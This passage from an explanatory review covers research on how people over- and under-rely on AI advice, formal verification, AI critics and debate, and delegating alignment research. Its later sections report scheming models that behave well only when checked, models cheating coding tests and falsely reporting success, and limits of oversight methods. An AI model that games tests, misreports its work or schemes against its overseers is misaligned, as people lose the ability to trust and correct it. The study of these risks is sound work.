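| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People who did not see the score expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Showing people the score corrected this overestimate for the two weaker versions, and people switched to their answers less often. But it clearly improved final accuracy only for the middle version.

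Telling people the AI's accuracy did not reduce under-reliance on the best version. People who worked with that version were right only about 37% of the time on their own and could have reached 60% by copying its every answer. Even those who knew its score ended up at 46%. They thought their own guesses were also right about 60% of the time, so they saw no reason to defer to the AI. The fact-checkers who gave their own evidence too much weight had a similar problem, which a figure for the AI's accuracy doesn't correct.

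An AI system can also withhold an answer, ideally when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

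Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it had not. Among the rest, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion, and that an occasional break prevents this. But they estimate that reduced mental effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

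Every recommendation in the experiment was sound, so the results concern only under-reliance. Accepting advice did not always improve a decision, because each decision had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended swapping one for the other. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would try to withhold it when unsure. That would improve the remaining advice but could withhold many correct answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. People might also come to trust the remaining advice too much, which this experiment could not detect.

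### Changing who answers when

Some designs make people think before they can rely on the AI, for example by requiring them to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, though people disliked the designs that reduced it most. However, people who answer first may stick to their answer. The hiring managers in Chen's study also had to decide first, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

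In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, which removes the step in which a person reacts to advice.

1. A person and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers the question without seeing the AI's answer, and that answer decides.

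They tested the tree on ten existing datasets with about 41,800 human judgements, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The tree beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Their reported averages imply roughly the following for 100 cases.

| First answers | Cases | Right after ordinary advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
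| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 77 |

People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly kept their own answer, adopting only 34% of the AI's right answers but also resisting 80% of its wrong ones. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, and chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right. They rejected only 47% of its wrong answers, because people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult. The tree therefore reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, which is worthwhile when the AI is usually right. It gained about 10 points on the cases the AI got right and lost about 12 on the others. If those figures stayed the same, the tree would do worse than ordinary advice when the AI was right less than about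 53% of the time.

The AI alone would also have been right in 77 of the 100 cases. On average, the tree recovered the accuracy people lost by resisting good advice but was no more accurate than the AI alone, although it did beat the AI in some datasets. It also needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. Nobody followed the procedure in these tests, since Berger and colleagues reconstructed its results from answers people had given separately. A person who knows they are breaking a tie may answer differently.

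The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. The least accurate third of people gained 17 points over ordinary advice when one of the most accurate people broke their ties, but lost about a point when another weak performer did. A law firm could have junior lawyers and an AI system judge each contract separately, then send only the disagreements to a senior lawyer. The shop owner would gain nothing by asking another shop owner. In one dataset, the tree did worse than some forms of advice with explanations. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews there were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to accept more of its answers.

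### Teaching people where AI fails

Brief training in how to use AI can do more harm than good. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. They accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the other students, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the other students.

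Students who took longer over answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that slowing people down may make them more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few students, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

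Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, of the German research centre TRR 318, encouraged people to distrust an AI system that helped them classify geometric shapes. The researchers made the system's advice worse as the experiment went on, so distrust should have become more useful. According to TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, encouraging distrust did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

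A longer workshop that included practice gave better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging and improving both requests and answers. Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

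Students who had attended the workshop used 52% of the poor requests, compared with 67% for the others. They used nearly as many of the good ones (74% against 79%), so they had not just become suspicious of everything. After using a poor request, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others, and they judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 students who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

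Training can also cover the specific tasks on which a model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a type of task is worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors on this type of task ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers on this type of task ÷ right answers on it

The study looked for types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong on at least a third of its attempts. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. There may therefore be less to teach people about better models, because more of their errors are scattered among tasks they usually get right. A person who avoids the AI for a whole type of task also loses its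 right answers, two for every wrong one at an error ratio of 0.5.

In the user study, people who learned a model's weak points became better at predicting when it would fail, but their accuracy when working with it did not improve. Someone who knows that a model is unreliable on a problem may still be unable to solve it herself. The training would be more useful to the shop owner, who could ask a lawyer about any clause the model was likely to get wrong.

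### Better judgement or a different threshold

Four of these experiments, including Berger's reanalysis, give enough figures for a rough estimate of d′. It is rough because the figures are group averages. In the table, the first number in each pair is without the remedy and the second is with it. The workshop row concerns suggested requests instead of answers, and the tree row covers only cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

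| Remedy | Wrong or poor output accepted | Right or good output rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the verdict (Warren and colleagues) | 36% → 39% | 27% → 24% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Explaining the AI's uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | 36% → 32% | 27% → 29% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Short text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 21% → 26% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
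| Confirmation tree (Berger and colleagues) | 20% → 53% | 66% → 29% | 0.4 → 0.5 |

The tree raised accuracy mostly by making people's final decisions follow the AI more often, since the AI was usually right. It hardly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Disclosing a system's accuracy also works by changing how much people accept its output. The short text made people follow the AI less often and may have made their judgement worse.

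The workshop is the most promising remedy in the table, although its effect on d′ is small enough to be due to chance. By the same calculation, the pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment raised d′ from 0.3 to 1.2, a larger increase than any in the table. The traffic light for physicians and the radiologists' step-by-step explanations may also improve discrimination, because both can draw attention to a particular fault.

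Hardly any of this evidence comes from ordinary work. Clerc's workshop took place in a school during class hours, but the researchers set the exercises. Qazi's study tested real physicians on fictional patients. After 20 hours of training in AI, the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still did much worse when the advice contained errors, so we can infer little from a workshop's effect two days later about how people will check AI output after months of using it.

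## Using machines to check work that people cannot check alone

Even with training and better displays, a person still has to do the checking. The shop owner could instead hand part of it to another machine, for example by using a second AI system to criticise her contract. This helps only if the second system detects faults that the first one missed, and if what she still has to judge herself is easier to judge than the contract.

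### What a proof checker guarantees

Machine checking is most reliable for mathematical proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any does not. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof or trust its author. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), a language model that writes nonsense in a proof therefore does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

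Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. In 11 days, the AI model Claude wrote a proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take about 150 days. But a reader who trusts Lean only has to check that the final theorem, a line or two of arithmetic, is Fermat's.

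Fermat's theorem is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Few people who need work checked can state what they want that exactly.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A theorem can also be about a program, so a proof can establish one of Wentworth's "for all" claims, such as that a piece of software is secure. Someone must first write a specification, which states what "secure" means.

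In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years. The usual comparison is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new project took a few weeks.

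Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any of them crashes it, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into theorems, each stating that the compiled program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

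The guarantee applies to a model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux, running one thread at a time. It covers only the entry points that the fuzz tests used. A library that calculates tax could satisfy a theorem of this kind and never crash, yet give every customer the wrong bill.

Wentworth once argued that proofs would save little human effort, because writing down exactly what a program should do takes about as much work as writing the program. The 123 libraries are a counterexample only for the simplest properties. Almost every program should run without crashing, and programmers had already written the tests, so the specifications took very little work. A full specification takes much more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts spent years on its specification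 before any proof mattered.

A Google project falls between these cases. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about the code behind the messaging service Signal, including a proof that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read, but people do have to trust about 26,000 other lines. These contain the specifications, which an AI agent wrote with human guidance, and a description of how the chip behaves, which others can reuse for different programs. AI has made the proof much easier to produce, and most of the remaining human work is deciding whether those 26,000 lines are right.

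### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

AI can also write the specification, but then somebody has to check it. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). When the system translated the claim into Lean, it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

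This mistake is common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system whose translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. If both figures cover the same statements, about a third of the translations that compiled meant something else. In another test, researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, and Claude gave roughly the textbook version from a well-known paper. Its description passed every automatic check but had little to do with the database. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the problem being hard, but the figures come from academic researchers.

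A dispute in early 2026 suggests that experts also get specifications wrong. Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software, had written a formal specification of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on encryption keys. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that this specification described a different function from the official standard, and dates the error to August 2024. Cryspen had also told the proof checker to accept without proof that its program matched the specification, so the checker never exposed the difference. Even a finished proof would have shown only that the program computed the wrong function. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it is important to be precise about such guarantees, and that the company had begun to revise its documentation.

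Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks this problem has become worse because proofs are now easy to produce. When verifying a program took years, the researchers had reputations to protect, and others assumed that they had proved something worthwhile. Other experts also reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software roughly a thousandfold, and few people review the definitions behind it. The label is now a weaker sign of quality, much as good prose is. Keles finds a bug report more convincing than a proof, because a person can follow the report and see the bug happen.

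Kleppmann also mentions the worry that an AI system might exploit a flaw in the proof checker itself, but he considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. Users of Lean now often run a separate tool to validate new proofs, which is an easy precaution. Proving the wrong theorem still seems a much more likely problem than a flaw in the checker's kernel.

None of this helps the shop owner much. Nobody has a formal definition of a contract that protects her, and if someone wrote one in Lean, she could not read it. Proof helps people who can judge a short specification but not a long program. Others have to trust that someone competent has read the specification.

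### Critics that point and people who judge

For work that nobody can specify formally, an AI system can look for faults and describe them in words. The hope is that people can confirm a fault more easily than they can find it themselves, as Christiano argued in disagreement with Wentworth.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model. They also found signs that models could detect flaws that they left out of their criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, and evaluators preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors, but it also reported bugs that did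 not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

The person's judgement still matters because some of a critic's objections are false. Suppose the owner has 100 contracts, 10 of them faulty, and a critic objects to 9 of the faulty ones and 18 of the sound ones. Then 18 of its 27 objections, or two-thirds, are mistaken.

| What the owner does with the objections | Faulty drafts caught | Sound drafts rejected | d′ |
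|---|---|---|---|
| Believes all of them | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 2.1 |
| Judges them fairly well | 8 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 2.7 |
| Believes a third of them, at random | 3 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 1.0 |

An owner who can judge the critic's objections does better than the critic alone. If she can't judge them, she would do better to accept every objection than to choose among them, though she would then reject a fifth of her sound contracts.

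Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to make judging easier. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each attacks the other's argument, and a person decides who won. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one point, so the person can judge that point without checking the whole argument. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle problems far harder than those in NP. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

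Early experiments with people gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that reading a single argument for each of two answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael and colleagues asked judges about stories they had not read. Human experts who had read the story argued for the answers and could show the judges short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two experts, and 74% of the time after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

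Khan and colleagues replaced the experts with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But like Skitka's students, whose gauges were always right, the judges had a source they could rely on, because a program checked the quotations against the story. In most real disputes, the quotations are also accurate, and people argue about what they mean.

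*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on a subject where people already have opinions, by asking them to judge claims about Covid. People who saw two AI systems debate were about 10 points more accurate than people who consulted a single system. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, who most needed the help.

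The way an AI assistant presents its help also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an assistant made people better at checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found. Similarly, an AI that reviews a contract is probably safer if it only points to clauses than if it also recommends whether to sign.

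### Shared blind spots

Asking several machines seems to be an easy way to catch what one of them misses. How much it helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. Then

share of errors that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent (*r* = 0), 12% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 20% when they miss the same errors.

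More checkers may not solve the problem, because some errors may be invisible to all of them. For example, the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.5 if one error in nine is invisible to every checker and each checker misses a tenth of the others at random. Out of 900 errors, each checker then misses the 100 invisible ones and about 80 of the other 800, or 20% in total.

| Checkers | Independent | One error in nine invisible to all | Identical |
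|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% missed | 20% missed | 20% missed |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 11.1% | 20% |

Checkers after the second add almost nothing. Someone who assumed the checkers were independent would think that ten of them had caught practically everything, when one error in nine remained. If the tenth checker finds nothing new, that could mean either that no errors remain or that all ten missed the same errors.

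Real AI models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, chance would give about 33%. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This supports the assumption by Catalini and colleagues that AI checkers miss some of what AI drafters get wrong. The 60% figure can't be applied to missing carve-outs, though, because giving the same wrong answer to a test question is different from overlooking the same gap in a contract.

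Adding a person who misses different errors than the machines do can help more than adding a better machine. In the middle column, ten machines all miss the same 11.1% of errors. Adding a lawyer who misses 40% of errors, unrelated to what the machines miss, would cut the share that goes unnoticed to 4.4%.

### Delegating research on AI safety

Shared blind spots matter most when nobody will discover the resulting errors in time. This may be true of alignment research, much of which several AI developers hope to delegate to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that delegating this research could go badly wrong even if the AI systems are trying to help. The paper comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one of its four authors is Irving, who helped invent debate.

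The plan they examine works in stages. Today's AI agents help researchers study the next model and estimate how likely it is to be *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the next model, which then helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research at each stage.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Reasonable experts may disagree about the result of a fuzzy task because it lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can check. Others, such as interpreting a model's safety test results, are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot test a powerful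 model by giving it a chance to do serious harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and guess how well the result predicts what the model would do if it had that chance.

People make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether", for which they had no good evidence. Later experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't count on later experiments to correct its mistakes, because researchers may not discover an error until they deploy a dangerous model.

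Errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research, for five reasons. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people don't notice. AI systems also make errors that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Agents that share training data and methods will tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have less time for each piece, and connections between the pieces are harder to trace. Finally, a solution for AI much more capable than people might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

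The study by Wen and colleagues gives some experimental support to the point about approval, despite its faults, and the results of Kim and colleagues fit the point about shared errors. The argument about strange errors could also support the opposite conclusion, since a strange error may be easier to see once someone looks. The argument about incomprehensible solutions concerns systems that don't exist yet. Nobody has compared human and AI alignment research of similar quality to see which contains more undetected errors, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But they report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

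### Adding up evidence that leans on one assumption

A conclusion drawn from several pieces of research can be wrong even if each piece is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence that a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose the researchers initially put the chance that the model is scheming at 50%. Suppose also that, if the theory is right, a harmless model produces a reassuring result 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, and that all ten results are reassuring. By Bayes' rule, each result triples the odds that the model is harmless, so ten independent results multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The chance of scheming falls below one in 50,000.

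Now suppose there was a 10% chance from the start that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, both kinds of model produce reassuring results 90% of the time. Then the chance of scheming after ten papers is about 9%. A thousand more papers that relied on the same theory would barely change that, so one good test of the theory would be more useful than all of them.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods do not solve this yet. These methods break a hard question into easier ones and assume that a person can answer each correctly. But some of the easier questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, whereas debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows from the last. Breaking up the question can still help if people judge the parts better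 than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often they do.

### Judging the process instead of the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, people trust a calculator's answer without redoing the multiplication because calculators have been right whenever anyone checked and engineers understand how they work. Similar evidence about an AI system could include how it behaves on tasks people can grade, how its developer trained it, and what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

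Carlsmith thinks AI systems could first do the experimental research, which people are better able to evaluate, including research on how to evaluate AI systems. People could then use the results to decide whether to trust AI with the more conceptual work, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. Nguyen similarly came to trust aeronautical engineers because their planes stay up, without following their reasoning.

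The difficulty is moving from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith's essay for the idea that researchers might learn to predict how AI behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another, but point out that nobody can measure this directly on a task nobody can grade. A scheming system would make the problem worse, since it could do honest work whenever it expected someone to check. Carlsmith treats scheming as a serious threat to the plan, while Bowkis and colleagues set it aside to show that there is a problem even without it.

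They do propose testing methods of supervision on tasks that experts can grade and other people can't. The shop owner could supervise an AI system as it drafted a contract, with a critic or a debate to help her, and a lawyer could then grade the result. If she did nearly as well as a lawyer would have, that would be some evidence for using the same method where there are no experts. The evidence would be weaker if the method worked only because the AI system had learned from lawyers' corrections.

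### Outsiders review a developer's risk report

Developers already write assessments of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models is low, partly because severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models and how it tested them. It labels each of these claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are, and a testing method that misses one form of misalignment could affect several of them at once. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is closely related to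 the models being assessed.

Anthropic also let outsiders review it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which becomes a weaker reason as models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

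The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to its data. Even so, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of their conclusions changed before publication. An outside review can also change the assessment. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

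When METR got more access, the new problem was that readers could see its conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its own research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to judge METR by its record and its independence, much as Goldman's novice judges an expert. Researchers at both organisations could see the evidence, but were unsure how to interpret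 much of it.

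## Trials, surveys and documented failures from workplaces

In an early 2025 trial by the non-profit METR, programmers rejected most of the code that AI wrote for them, yet believed that AI was saving them time when it was actually slowing them down.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and developers were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with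 built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

On these averages, a developer with a task that takes 100 minutes without AI expected to need 76 minutes with AI, took 119, and afterwards believed it had taken about 80.

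The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they had a good idea of which tasks were long. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Experience did little to correct this belief, probably because someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

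The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept, so careless acceptance of bad code does not explain the lost time. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, although they could have ignored the AI whenever they expected it to be useless. Their main mistake was therefore in deciding whether to ask for a draft at all, which people can get wrong even if they judge each draft well.

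The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers reported their own hours, although screen recordings allowed some checking. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, so the result may not apply to small projects or unfamiliar code. The trial did not measure how many faults remained unnoticed in the finished code.

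Becker and colleagues cite other trials in which AI raised programmers' output by 14 to 51%, but those trials measured output by counts such as lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

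METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

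Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the trial probably underestimates how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that would take AI two hours and a person 20. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

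For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. Over all 100 tasks, AI saves 21.5% of the total time. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the trial finds a saving of only 5%, even though it assigns the remaining tasks at random.

The refusals are not good evidence that AI saves time, since the developers in the first trial also expected it to and were wrong. Still, METR believes developers were probably getting more speed from AI by early 2026 than a year before, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The first trial is better evidence that experienced people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still misjudge its effect on their work.

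METR also tried a cheaper method. It collected 5,305 session records from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and asked a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 (METR, 2026). METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because people give AI some tasks they would never have done by hand, and saving ten hours on an unimportant task is worth less than ten hours.

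### When the advice at work is wrong

A 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group used realistic tasks to test whether people follow bad advice, which speed trials do not show. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, some of whom worked for the firm, gave some of the consultants GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, those consultants completed 12.2% more than consultants without it. The researchers also designed a business problem to be beyond the model, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly.

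GPT-4 therefore helped or harmed consultants' work, depending on the task. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had, because GPT-4's answers were plausible in both cases. The experiment used only one problem on which GPT-4 did harm, so it cannot show how often consultants meet such problems in their work. Newer models could probably solve many of the problems that GPT-4 got wrong.

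*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a trial in which Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya access to advice from GPT-4. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those whose businesses were doing badly got worse results. The more successful owners may have been better at choosing which advice to follow, as the senior trainee radiologists were. They may also have had more money and staff to act on good advice. In most other trials that Shen and Tamkin review, including ones in call centres, law and writing, AI helped less skilled workers most. Business advice may differ because the owner has to decide for herself, before acting on it, whether it suits her particular shop.

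### What programmers learn when AI helps

AI help that improves people's current work could also leave them less able to judge later work. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Without AI, everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, to test whether they could explain Trio's main ideas, read code and find errors in it.

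The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average than those without it. That is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The groups' averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed for checking AI code.

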